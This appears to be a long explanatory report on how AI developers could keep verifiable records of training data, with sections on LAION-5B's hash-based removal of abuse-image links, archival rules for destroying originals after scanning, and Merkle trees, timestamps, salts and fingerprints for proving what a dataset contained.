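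### LAION-5B, a dataset made of links

LAION-5B was a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. LAION, the nonprofit that published it, took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It did not distribute the images, so developers had to download them from the original websites. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the list was a source for leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Two developers who downloaded the images a year apart could both truthfully report using LAION-5B even if they had trained on different pictures.

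Some links stop working because a site closes or its owner takes the image down, and an auditor can see that these have failed. Other links still work but lead to a different image, perhaps because the owner replaced the original or someone else bought the expired domain name. Without a hash of the original image, the auditor has no way to notice the change.

In March 2023, LAION computed hashes for the images in LAION-5B, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had studied how an attacker could insert false images into a dataset by changing content (LAION, 2024). Anyone downloading an image could then check that it was the one LAION had hashed. The hashes could not recover a lost image or reveal a change made after the list was assembled in 2022 but before the hashing in 2023.

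In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that 1,008 working links in LAION-5B led to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline on December 19 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. Finding the remaining links was difficult because viewing or keeping such images is a crime in many countries.

LAION therefore matched the hashes it had computed in 2023 against lists of hashes of known abuse images kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Thiel supplied more hashes from his own investigation. Because LAION compared only hashes, its staff did not have to open any links.

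| Supplier of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION puts the total at 2,236 links, which is less than the sum of the three rows, presumably because the lists overlap. It infers that about 1,228 of these links were dead, because Thiel found only 1,008 that worked. This is not a fair estimate of how fast ordinary links decay, because child-protection groups try to get these images taken down.

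LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners. That is a little too strong, because the hashes it used, MD5 and SHA-1, match only identical files and would have missed a resized copy of a known image. Images that nobody had yet identified would not have matched either. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the links were found only through Thiel's hashes. The lists also keep changing. IWF updates its list of web addresses twice a day, according to its *Our Dynamic Lists*, so an auditor repeating the comparison would need to know which version of each list LAION used.

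LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. Besides the matched links, it removed about 65 million entries from one version and 176 million from a stricter one, mainly using software that estimates how likely an image is to be sexually explicit. LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs, roughly 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. The removals it lists don't account for the whole difference. The rest may have a simple explanation, such as images that were already offline when LAION computed its hashes, but a log with a reason for each removal would have shown what it was.

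The large removals also help protect the public, because anyone who compares the old and new lists will find tens of millions of links missing and cannot tell from this which ones led to abuse images. But an auditor who later wants to know whether a particular image generator trained on such images would need the original list, its hashes and a record of what the developer managed to download. Although LAION had good reason to ask people to delete or clean their copies of that list, a trusted body with legal permission to hold one could have kept it for investigators.

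### Checking a record when the items are gone

All these documents are the developer's own account of its data. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between checking that a developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed everything. They consider the second very difficult for an auditor who does not already know what to look for. In their view, people need to be able to search the training set to find out whether a model trained on their data. They found no policy that requires developers to allow this, and the EU's public summary and California's disclosure law both require only descriptions.

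They compare these disclosures with food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random testing, but anyone can still buy a product and send it to a laboratory. Nobody can check a disclosure this way once the developer has destroyed the training data. In *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) make a related criticism of the documentation that the EU's code of practice asks developers to write about their filtering. They argue that it relies on trust and that regulators check it only after someone reports or detects an infringement.

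Readers can sometimes find errors in a document by comparing its parts. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two cases in which a description implied that native speakers had written the material but the methods section contradicted it. Consistency is much weaker evidence that a document is accurate, since a developer that left 200,000 pirated books out of its manifest could leave them out of the totals too. Shen and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to leave things out, because an honest disclosure can invite a lawsuit that costs more than the penalty for inadequate disclosure. Publishing a hash of the manifest would let auditors check that nobody had changed it since, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

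To check a developer's manifest, auditors need records that someone other than the developer keeps. Suppose an auditor picks 200 purchases at random from the manifest and asks the booksellers to confirm them. If they confirm all 200, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the listed purchases are false. This test doesn't detect purchases missing from the manifest. To check for those, the auditor would pick 200 sales to the developer at random from the booksellers' records and look for each one in the manifest.

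Common Crawl's archives allow a similar check on web pages, as long as the pages are still in the archives. The catalogues of pirate libraries help less. They do not record who downloaded what, so an auditor cannot use them to find a pirated book that the developer never listed.

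## How archives decide when an original may be destroyed after copying

Archives and government offices have been copying paper records and destroying the originals for decades. Like an AI developer that pulps the books it scans, they can't compare a copy with its original once the paper is gone, so they try to resolve any doubts about the copy beforehand. The United States and Germany have both published detailed procedures for this, and most of the steps would also work for scanned books.

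### What makes a record trustworthy

In her 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity*, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti distinguished two kinds of trust in records. A record is *reliable* if people can trust it as a statement of fact, which depends on who made it and how carefully. It is *authentic* if it is the document people take it to be. InterPARES, the international research project Duranti has led since 1999, divides authenticity into identity (who made the record, when and for what purpose) and integrity (whether the record is complete and unaltered in every respect that matters).

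By these definitions, a manifest that omits pirated books can be authentic but unreliable, and a hash helps to show only its integrity.

Archivists rely on procedure and custody partly because a digital file has no physical traces to examine, such as the ink and parchment of a medieval charter. An archive also has to keep copying the file to new disks and sometimes convert it to new formats. InterPARES concluded that archives cannot preserve an electronic record itself, only the ability to reproduce it. Archivists therefore want a *chain of custody*, an unbroken account of who held an item and what they did to it. They presume that a record is authentic if staff made it in the normal course of their work and the archive can account for it from then on.

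US federal law (28 U.S.C. § 1732) similarly allows a business that routinely copies its records to destroy the originals unless another law requires it to keep them. An accurate copy is then as admissible in court as the original.

### The American procedure

Congress changed the law on federal records in 2014. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) explains that it must now issue standards for digital copying "with a view to the disposal of the original records". An agency also needs a *retention schedule* that authorizes it to destroy the paper. For each type of record, the schedule sets how long the agency keeps the records and whether it then destroys them or transfers them to the archives.

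An *appraisal*, an archivist's judgement of the records' value, supports each entry in the schedule. For example, in NARA's *GRS 4.5, Digitizing Records* (2025), a draft revision of the schedule for scanned paper, the appraiser reasoned that the paper has no further value once the agency has scanned it and validated the scan, because the scan becomes the official record.

eCFR's *Electronic Records Management* (2009) contains the rules for the scanning itself, which NARA has extended several times since. They are strictest for permanent records, which the agency will eventually hand over to NARA. Before scanning, the agency makes an inventory that notes any gaps, and it limits access to the paper so that nobody can add or remove anything. Without the inventory, a file that went missing on the way to the scanner might leave no trace.

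Modern printed text needs at least 300 pixels per inch, and photographs and fine detail need 400. Staff can't rely on the scanner's advertised resolution, so at the start of each workday they scan a card printed with known greys, colours and distances, and software measures the errors in the image. NARA set no single image standard for temporary records because agencies use them for such different purposes (Federal Register, 2019).

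Software then checks that every image file opens and has the right format and resolution. People inspect a random sample of ten records or 10% of each batch, whichever is larger, unless the agency has its own statistically valid plan. They also compare the paper with the scans to confirm that the scans are complete and in the same order. If 1% or more of the inspected records fail the image standards, the agency must find the cause, rescan the affected records and inspect again.

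The agency also records descriptive details (*metadata*), such as the title, creator and date of the original and the scanner model. Hashes are optional, and an agency that uses them can wait until the records are no longer in active use. Someone could alter a scan in the meantime, so a developer keeping records of training data should hash each scan before destroying the paper.

After scanning, staff who did not carry out the inspections validate the project. They confirm that every record in the inventory has a scan or a note explaining why it is missing. The agency then considers whether a lawsuit or someone's legal rights require it to keep the paper. If not, it may destroy the paper under the schedule in NARA's *Request for Disposition Authority* (2023).

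Some originals are exempt. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 4.5, Digitizing Records*, updated in November 2026, excludes permanent records from before 1950 and any record with *intrinsic value*, meaning only the physical original is acceptable for preservation. NARA also describes an agency that rescans papers because the first scans were poor. The agency may need to keep the poor scans if it used them to decide who qualified for benefits, because they show what the decision-maker saw. A developer that rescans its books should likewise keep the earlier text if a model has already trained on it.

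The American rules for permanent records are a poor model for a developer in one respect. Under the schedule, an agency may destroy its project paperwork, including the inspection results, once NARA has accepted custody of the scans. NARA can do without the paperwork because it is an independent custodian and receives the metadata. A developer has no such custodian, so the rule for temporary records suits it better. Under that rule, the agency keeps the validation paperwork for as long as it keeps the scans.

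### Agencies that check their own work

Different staff inspect and validate a project, but they usually work for the same agency. Potter (2026), who writes about records policy, criticises this arrangement in *Who Validates the Validator?*. NARA writes the standards and can investigate afterwards, but it does not inspect the paper originals before an agency destroys them. According to Potter, the Netherlands, France and Spain require an outside archival decision before originals are destroyed.

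Potter reports that the US Patent and Trademark Office scanned permanent trademark records and destroyed the paper without authority. NARA opened an investigation in 2021 and confirmed the allegation three years later, too late to save the originals. He also reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had scanned more than four million records under an older authorisation. When new standards arrived in 2023, the commission could not rescan the records to meet them because the paper was gone.

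NARA's *Federal Agency Records Management 2024 Annual Report* found that 86% of agencies said they used the digitisation standards, but only 71% said they had a process for validating the results. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how well the agencies did the work. When NARA checked some of the agencies' answers to a question about schedules for electronic messages, 47% of those it checked were wrong. Federal agencies have a legal duty to keep records, and a national archive can investigate them. An AI developer checking its own scans would have no such duty or outside oversight unless a law or contract imposed them.

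### Germany's rules for replacing paper

German offices distinguish *replacement scanning*, after which they may destroy the paper, from *supplementary scanning*, which produces a working copy while the paper remains the legal original. Federal agencies may use replacement scanning if they follow the state of the art. According to the German federal archives' guide *Verfahren des Scannens in der elektronischen Aktenführung* (Bundesarchiv, 2024), this can mean following RESISCAN, a technical guideline from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

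BSI (2017) acknowledges in version 1.1 of the guideline that destroying an original always reduces the value of the evidence. The procedure is meant to make up for as much of that loss as possible. Staff first rate how much protection each type of document needs, and the more sensitive types get stricter security and audits at least every three years. The paper may be destroyed only after quality control is complete. According to the BSI, the current version is 1.5, from December 2024, and certification is voluntary.

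Each scan should have a *transfer note* that stays linked to it. The note records the person responsible, the time, the equipment and procedure, anything unusual, and the result of the quality check. It also states that the scan matches the paper in appearance and content. The American rules call for much of the same information but spread it across project files. A transfer note would be more convenient for an auditor who wants to know how the developer scanned one disputed book.

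The guideline bans a type of image compression called symbol coding, which saves space by storing one picture of a letter or digit and reusing it wherever a similar shape appears. If the software mistakes a 6 for an 8, the scan will show a sharp 8. David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, found Xerox machines making this kind of error in 2013. Inspectors looking for blur would miss it, and after the paper was destroyed an auditor could detect it only by finding another copy.

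The BSI also recommends scanning documents before anyone works on them. It cites a 2014 simulation study that found a copy is easier to defend if it was scanned early or by a third party, because often nobody yet has a motive to falsify it. A developer therefore has a reason to scan and hash its books before a dispute begins. Using an outside contractor also helps, though less if the developer is the contractor's only large customer. The BSI recommends unannounced spot checks on contractors.

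German agencies usually keep the paper for a few days or weeks after replacement scanning, according to the Bundesarchiv. This allows time to check the quality of the scans and to notice if an original is still needed. Documents whose legal value depends on a watermark or a fluorescent seal should stay on paper. The Bundesarchiv also advises offices to store these separately from the paper awaiting destruction, to prevent accidental shredding.

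### Keeping track after the paper is gone

A *certificate of destruction* is a statement signed by whoever destroyed the material. It normally gives the date, the method and a description of the material. The description is often only a number of boxes or a weight, which can't show that a particular book was included. To make the certificate useful, a developer would need to put its own batch numbers on it and keep a list of the books in each batch. An auditor would still be relying on the signer's word.

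The files that replace the paper must be maintained for as long as anyone may want to check them. Space agencies developed a general model for this, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), for their own data, and it became an international standard in 2003. An archive that follows OAIS stores each file with evidence that it is unchanged and a record of its origin, access rights and relation to other files. It also stores whatever a future reader needs to understand the file, which for tokenised training data would include the token dictionary.

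PREMIS, a metadata standard that the Library of Congress maintains, lets archives record what happens to a file. Each event has a type, a date, an outcome, and links to the files involved and to the person or software responsible. One entry might record that version 3 of a cleaning program removed the page headers from a scanned book on May 4, and another that an employee deleted the page images in June. The entries can outlast the files, so an auditor could still see that the images had existed and who deleted them. A single event can cover many files, which keeps the log manageable when one program processes a million books.

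Archivists use the term *fixity* to mean that a file has not changed since it was recorded. They test this by recomputing the file's hash at regular intervals and comparing it with the recorded value. If the hashes differ, they restore the file from another copy and log the repair. At 500 megabytes per second, one machine would take about 50 hours to rehash about 90 terabytes of scans from two million books. These checks detect accidental damage well, but they do not protect against a developer that replaces both the file and its recorded hash, so someone outside the company should hold a dated copy of the hashes.

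### The newspapers that libraries threw away

For much of the 20th century, American libraries microfilmed their newspapers and then discarded the paper. The novelist Nicholson Baker attacked the practice in *Double Fold* (2001). The title refers to a test of whether paper was too brittle to last, in which librarians folded the corner of a page back and forth until it broke. Baker objected that readers turn pages and do not fold them. He took a book that would have failed the test and turned one of its pages hundreds of times without harming it.

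Baker argued that the microfilms were often poor substitutes. They were mostly black and white, so they lost the colour of the comics and illustrations in papers such as Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World*. Some pages were illegible and some issues were missing. Many libraries also relied on the same film, so if each discarded its original newspapers, a page the camera operator had skipped could disappear from all of them. Baker bought newspapers that the British Library was selling off and set up a charity to store them. Duke University took over the collection in 2004.

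Richard Cox, who taught archival studies at the University of Pittsburgh, replied in *Vandals in the Stacks?* (2002) that no institution can keep everything and that choosing what to keep is a large part of an archivist's job. Other librarians pointed out that microfilm had let people read newspapers hundreds of miles from the nearest paper copy, and that storing paper properly is expensive. These are good reasons to make copies and discard some originals, but they don't justify discarding a newspaper without first checking the film, a mistake the American and German rules now try to prevent.

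Baker and Cox also disagreed about who should decide. Cox trusted trained professionals to choose what to keep. Baker wanted publicly funded libraries to publish lists of what they discarded so that outsiders could judge their decisions. A developer could similarly publish a list of titles a month before pulping them. This would make little difference for a common paperback, because thousands of other copies exist, but a library might recognise a rare edition and ask for it.

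### Applying the procedure to two million books

Suppose a developer scans two million books in six months. The table below estimates the work, assuming an average of 300 pages per book, 5,000 batches of 400 books, and 25 scanners running for 130 working days. It allows 15 seconds to log a book, two seconds to inspect a page, five minutes a day to test each scanner, and 15 minutes to validate and release a batch.

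| Step | What the developer records | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory before cutting | Barcode, edition, invoice, damage, missing pages | 8,300 |
| Daily scanner tests | Test image and measurements for each scanner | 270 |
| Visual inspection of 10% of books | Inspector, books checked, faults, rescans | 33,300 |
| Independent validation | Books received, scanned and rejected; reviewer's signature | 830 |
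| Release and pulping | Check for lawsuits; batch number, date, method, witness | 420 |

The total is about 43,000 hours, or 24 people working for a year. At $40 an hour, that would be $1.7 million, or 86 cents per book. Visual inspection takes more than three-quarters of the time. If the developer inspected only one randomly chosen book from each batch, the total would fall to about 10,700 hours and the cost to 21 cents per book. Inspectors would still catch any fault that affected a whole batch, such as a badly set scanner. They would miss most faults in individual books, so software would also need to check that the page numbers in every book run in sequence.

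A waiting period would mainly require storage space. At this pace, the contractor would scan about 77,000 books a week. Keeping the paper for four weeks would require storing about 300,000 unbound books, which would fill nearly four miles of shelving at HathiTrust's ratio of volumes to shelf length. The loose pages would be easier to store in boxes on pallets, as long as each box was labeled with its batch number.

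The developer could also keep one random book from each batch permanently. Those 5,000 books would need only about 310 feet of shelving. Someone other than the contractor should choose them after the scanning, so that the contractor can't take special care over them. If an auditor compared all 5,000 with their scans and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of the books, or about 1,200, had faulty scans. The developer should also keep any book that few libraries hold, but leave those out of the calculation because it did not choose them at random.

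Keeping the paper books has a legal drawback. The court in Anthropic's case accepted the scanning partly because each scan replaced a printed book. A developer that kept both the book and the scan could not use that argument for the 5,000 books in the sample (a quarter of one percent of the total). It could ask the copyright owners for permission, but if many refused, the remaining books would no longer be a random sample.

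These steps would give an auditor good evidence that the scans are accurate and that the developer owned the books. To cover training as well, the developer would have to extend the event log through cleaning, filtering and selection.

### How well the comparison with archives holds up

Early archival ideas about AI data had little to do with destruction. *Lessons from Archives* (2020), by Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru, is mainly about bias and consent. It contrasts machine-learning researchers, who often collected whatever they could find, with archives that have written collection policies and several layers of review. *An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data* (2024), by Meera Desai and colleagues, goes further and describes training datasets as informal archives because their makers, like archivists, decide which knowledge other people can reach.

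InterPARES Trust AI, the latest phase of Duranti's project, began in 2021 and studies the use of AI in archives and what archival theory can contribute to AI. Some of its researchers work on *paradata*, which is information about how people and tools produced a record. For a training corpus, this would include each filter's version, its settings and who approved them. Developers already have much of this information in their code and logs, so they would mainly need to stop deleting it.

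The archival scholar Michelle Caswell complained in 2016 that scholars in the humanities write about "the archive" while ignoring the work of actual archivists. Her complaint also applies to training data. A web crawl involves no archival appraisal, and the company that owns it may delete it at any time unless the law requires keeping it. Calling it an archive could make it sound better documented than it is.

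Published books also differ from the papers these procedures were designed for. In Duranti's theory, a record is a document that someone makes or receives in the course of practical activity, such as a letter or a tax form, and often only one copy exists. A mass-market novel is a publication with many copies, so its text will probably survive even if a developer pulps ten thousand copies. The developer's own records are its invoices, scanning logs and training settings. Nobody else has these, and an auditor could not replace them by buying another copy of the novel.

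## Hashes, Merkle trees and timestamps

An auditor who relies on a developer's scanning logs and manifest needs to know that nobody rewrote them after a dispute began. A developer can show this by publishing a *commitment*, a short value, usually a hash, that fixes a set of data as of a certain date without revealing it. A 32-byte commitment can cover five million books. Years after deleting the files, the developer can use the commitment to prove that a particular book was on the original list.

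### Why hashes are hard to fake

SHA-256, the hash function that most systems use, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. The function is useful because nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash.

A hash function has *second-preimage resistance* if an attacker who has one file, such as a scan of a novel, cannot feasibly find a different file with the same hash. It has *collision resistance* if the attacker cannot feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Finding such a pair is easier than matching a particular file, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. If hashes had only three digits, an attacker would have to try about 700 files for an even chance of matching one particular hash, but only 38 for an even chance that some pair matched. Finding a SHA-256 collision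 by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, or around ten billion years for the whole Bitcoin network at roughly 10^21 hashes a second.

Collision resistance matters here because the developer chooses the files and may be the suspect. A developer that could produce collisions could prepare two files with the same hash, train on the pirated one and later show an auditor the legitimate one. Researchers produced collisions for MD5, an older function, in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, so a developer should use neither for its own commitments. But nobody has a practical way to find a second preimage for either function, and the people who uploaded books to the pirate libraries had no reason to prepare colliding pairs, so the MD5 values in those libraries' catalogues are still good evidence.

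### A tree over four documents

The simplest commitment to a collection is one hash of the whole list, but checking a single item then requires the entire list. In the late 1970s, the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised a way to avoid this. In a *Merkle tree*, a program hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one value, the *root*, is left.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a three-digit toy hash. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and start with the number of the first letter. For each further letter, multiply the total by 37, add the letter's number and keep the last three digits. For the word RYE, 18 × 37 + 25 = 691, and 691 × 37 + 5 = 25,572, so the hash is 572. To join two hashes, multiply the left one by 37, add the right one and keep the last three digits.

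| Item | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Document 1, "RYE" | as above | 572 |
| Document 2, "OAT" | same rule | 592 |
| Document 3, "FIG" | same rule | 554 |
| Document 4, "JAM" | same rule | 740 |
| Documents 1 and 2 | 572 × 37 + 592 = 21,756 | 756 |
| Documents 3 and 4 | 554 × 37 + 740 = 21,238 | 238 |
| Root | 756 × 37 + 238 = 28,210 | 210 |

The developer publishes the root, 210, and later deletes the documents. A claimant who has a copy of FIG asks whether it was in the collection. The developer answers with an *inclusion proof*, the two hashes the claimant can't compute alone, which are 740 (to go on the right) and 756 (to go on the left). The claimant hashes FIG to get 554, joins it with 740 to get 238, and joins 756 with that to get 210. This matches the published root, so FIG was in the collection. If the claimant's document had been FOG, the same steps would have given 424,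 which doesn't match.

The toy hash is easy to cheat. The string DBD also hashes to 554, so it would pass the same test. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute with SHA-256.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes the same check for a tree of any size. Berghoff works at the BSI, the German information-security office that also wrote the scanning guideline. He proposes storing each training item's number and hash in the tree. He insists that the developer sign the root, because otherwise someone could replace both the tree and the root.

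Developers can also hash other facts along with each item. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, adds each item's position, so nobody can later reorder the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds the source, the licence and a hash describing the preprocessing. A developer could not then relabel a pirated book as a purchased one after publishing the root. But a claimant who has only the text can't compute the hash without being told the exact source and licence entries. Storing the text's hash and the other facts as separate entries avoids this problem.

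### Large collections and missing items

Each extra level doubles the number of items a tree can hold, so proofs stay short even for very large collections. A tree with 23 levels can hold 8.4 million items, and one with 34 levels can hold 17 billion.

| | 5 million books | 10 billion web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes in an inclusion proof | 23 | 34 |
| Size of the proof | 736 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
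| List of all the item hashes | 160 MB | 320 GB |
| Published root | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |

The developer has to keep the list of item hashes, since it can't produce proofs from the root alone. The hashes higher in the tree take up about as much space again, but the developer can recalculate them from the list. Berghoff suggests joining hashes in fours instead of pairs where storage is limited. This cuts the total space by about a third but makes the proofs longer, because each level then needs three neighbouring hashes instead of one. For five million books, a proof would grow from 23 hashes to 36.

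To show that an item is absent, the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree. In the example, the sorted hashes are 554, 572, 592 and 740, and the root becomes 234. Someone asks about TEA, which hashes to 566. The developer shows that 554 is first in the list and 572 is second. If TEA were included, 566 would be between them, so TEA is not in the collection. For ten billion documents, this *exclusion proof* consists of two inclusion proofs and the two neighbouring hashes, about 2.2 kilobytes in total.

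The argument fails if the list is not sorted, because the developer could have put TEA at the end. An auditor with access to the whole list can check the order once. Another solution is a *sparse Merkle tree*, which gives every possible hash a single fixed place.

An exclusion proof covers only the value used to sort the tree. A developer that sorts by file hash can show that one exact file is missing. If it also builds a tree sorted by ISBN, it can show that no entry has a given ISBN, which is closer to what an author wants to know. Other editions of the same novel have different ISBNs, however, so each needs its own proof.

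### Proving the date

A commitment made after a lawsuit begins is much weaker evidence than one made before it, so the developer also needs evidence of the date. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get a *trusted timestamp*. The developer sends a hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The service never receives the data. Its signature shows that the hash existed by that time, provided the service's clock was right and nobody stole its signing key. The European Union's eIDAS regulation gives extra legal weight to timestamps from services that meet its requirements. EU courts must presume that the date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since, unless someone shows otherwise.

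A developer could timestamp one manifest that includes the pirated books and another that omits them, then show whichever suited the developer. Preventing this requires a public record of every commitment the developer makes, and a rule that unrecorded commitments do not count.

Web security has a working model for auditable records. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and created false ones that let them impersonate Google and other sites. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. Chrome and Safari now reject certificates that lack evidence that they were logged. Anyone can search the logs, so a company can notice a certificate it never requested.

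Each log is a Merkle tree to which the operator can only add entries. Suppose the tree of four documents, whose root is 210, gains four more with a joint hash of 905. The new root is 210 × 37 + 905 = 8675, or 675 after dropping the first digit. Anyone who saved the old root can get 905 from the log and check that the two combine to give the new root. If the operator had altered one of the first four entries, the log's new root would almost certainly not match. For larger trees, this check needs only a few dozen hashes.

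A dishonest operator could still show one tree to a regulator and another to a journalist. Independent witnesses can prevent this by comparing the roots they have received and signing the ones they agree on. Printing the root somewhere public also works. In 1995 Surety, a timestamping company, began publishing a weekly hash in the notices section of the *New York Times*. A forger would have to alter library copies all over the world to change one of these hashes.

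The OVIG proposal stores only the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The choice of blockchain matters if the evidence has to last for decades. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, while some other blockchains have had repeated ones. A developer could also use several of these methods at once, because a root takes up almost no space.

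### When the cryptography weakens

Anyone who could forge a timestamping service's signature could invent a commitment and backdate it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to adopt those standards sooner and to make it easy to swap one algorithm for another. Neither announcement was about hash functions, but many timestamping services sign with older algorithms.

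RFC 4998, a 2007 standard for keeping evidence over long periods, gives a procedure for renewing old timestamps. While people still trust the old signature, the owner gets a new timestamp that covers the old one and uses a stronger algorithm. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed before anybody could have forged it. The owner can repeat this for as long as necessary without the original data. A renewal made after the old algorithm has failed proves little, because the old timestamp might be a forgery.

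A weakened hash function is a harder problem, because the RFC 4998 procedure then requires rehashing the original data with a stronger function, which is impossible once the developer has destroyed the data. If attackers learn only to make collisions in 2035, a list of hashes from 2026 remains good evidence, because a developer would have needed that ability in 2026 to cheat. But if they learn to find second preimages, anyone could make a different file that matches an old hash, and the list would no longer identify the original.

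The easiest precaution is to compute two hashes of each item before destroying it, using functions with different designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. A forger would then have to find a single file that matched both. For five million books, the second set of hashes would take up another 160 megabytes.

### What someone can test after the destruction

Nobody can recover a book from its hash, so a hash is useful only to someone who has a file to compare with it. Copies of a pirated e-book are often identical, because people pass on the same file, and a web page may survive in the Common Crawl archive exactly as the developer received it. But nobody else has a developer's own scan unless the contractor or a custodian kept a copy.

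Scanning another copy of the same paperback will not reproduce the original hash. Dust, lighting and the angle of the page change the image slightly, and even a slight change produces a completely different hash. The extracted text will be closer to the original but still won't match. If the software misreads one character in a thousand, each scan of a 500,000-character novel will contain about 500 errors, mostly in different places from one scan to the next.

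Hashes of single sentences match much more often. At the same error rate, a sentence of 100 characters would be identical in both scans about 82% of the time. This is why Ben Zhao's method in the Anthropic case, which compared hashes of sentences, could handle imperfect copies. If a developer saved those hashes before deleting its files, others could run the test later. At 5,000 sentences per book, five million books would need 800 gigabytes for full hashes, or 200 gigabytes for only the first eight bytes of each.

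Each book therefore needs several entries.

| Entry | Who could test it later |
|---|---|
| Hash of the page images | Someone with an identical copy of the scan, such as a custodian |
| Hash of the extracted text | Someone with that exact text, or with the same images and OCR software |
| Hashes of the sentences | Anyone who has the text from another scan or an e-book |
| ISBN | Anyone who knows the edition, though the entry shows only what the developer wrote down |

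*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) recommends a similar combination for music. For material from the web, it says developers should record at least the address and the time of download. For recordings from other sources, it recommends the industry's standard identification numbers or, where those are missing, audio fingerprints to match the recordings against public databases. One of its examples is AudioSet, a collection of more than two million ten-second sound clips that identifies its sources by YouTube video ID. If YouTube removes a video, the ID can no longer be used to find the recording, but a fingerprint would still match another copy.

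### Fingerprints for near-copies

A *fingerprint* in this sense is a short summary that changes only a little when the content changes a little. The usual one for text is *MinHash*, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find duplicate pages for the AltaVista search engine. A program splits the text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, hashes every run and keeps the smallest value. It repeats this with 128 different hash functions to get 128 values.

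To compare two texts, the program counts how many of the 128 values agree. Every run found in either text is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two texts' values match only if that run appears in both. The share of matching values therefore estimates the share of all these runs that the texts have in common. For two scans with the error rate above, about 89% of the values should match, give or take three percentage points. At four bytes per value, fingerprints would take 2.6 gigabytes for five million books and about five terabytes for ten billion web documents.

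Unlike an exact hash, a fingerprint can match the wrong item. Two editions of a textbook may share most of their sentences, and so may the privacy policies of two unrelated websites. A fingerprint can also miss a real copy. If an anthology includes a complete short story that makes up a twentieth of its text, the story and the anthology have only about 5% of their runs in common. An auditor should use fingerprints to find likely matches and then look for better evidence, such as sentence hashes spread evenly through the text.

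Kyrychenko and colleagues describe *perceptual hashes*, which stay similar when someone resizes, crops or compresses an image. LAION used exact hashes to remove illegal images from LAION-5B, and these could not catch altered copies that perceptual hashes would have caught. YouTube and Facebook use perceptual hashes to find copyrighted uploads, but Kyrychenko and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies use them systematically on training data.

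Shen and colleagues consider this need for exactness a key drawback of cryptographic methods in general, and suggest that hashes may work mainly for things with one standard form, such as metadata and training timestamps. That seems too pessimistic for pirated e-books and archived web pages, where identical files are common, but it is a fair description of scanned books.

### Keeping the list private

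Developers often treat their choice of training data as a trade secret, and a published list of hashes can reveal it. If the list contains hashed ISBNs, anyone with a modern graphics card could identify every book on it. There are at most two billion possible 13-digit ISBNs, and the card can compute more than ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so hashing them all would take less than a second. Whole books are harder to guess, but a competitor that owned the same e-books could hash each one and look for a match. A short personal record, such as a name and a date of birth, is almost as easy to guess as an ISBN.

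Publishing only the root prevents most of this, but the lowest hash in a proof usually belongs to a single neighbouring item, which the recipient may be able to guess. Berghoff argues that the intermediate hashes in a proof reveal nothing about the data, which is right only for hashes that cover many items.

The standard remedy is a *salt*, a random number that the developer adds to each item before hashing it. Without the salt, an outsider can't test a guess. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying the owners of training data, uses one for this purpose. However, an author with a legitimate question about a book then needs the developer to reveal that book's salt. If the developer lost its salts, or claimed to have lost them, the whole commitment would be useless, so a custodian should hold a copy. Each item also needs its own salt, so that revealing one doesn't let anyone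 test guesses about the others.

Random salts also interfere with exclusion proofs, because they leave an absent item with no definite place in the sorted order. A *verifiable random function* solves this by letting the developer use a secret key to compute where any item would have to be, then prove that the calculation is correct without revealing the key. The method already works on a large scale in WhatsApp's public directory of encryption keys.

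### Hash evidence in American courts

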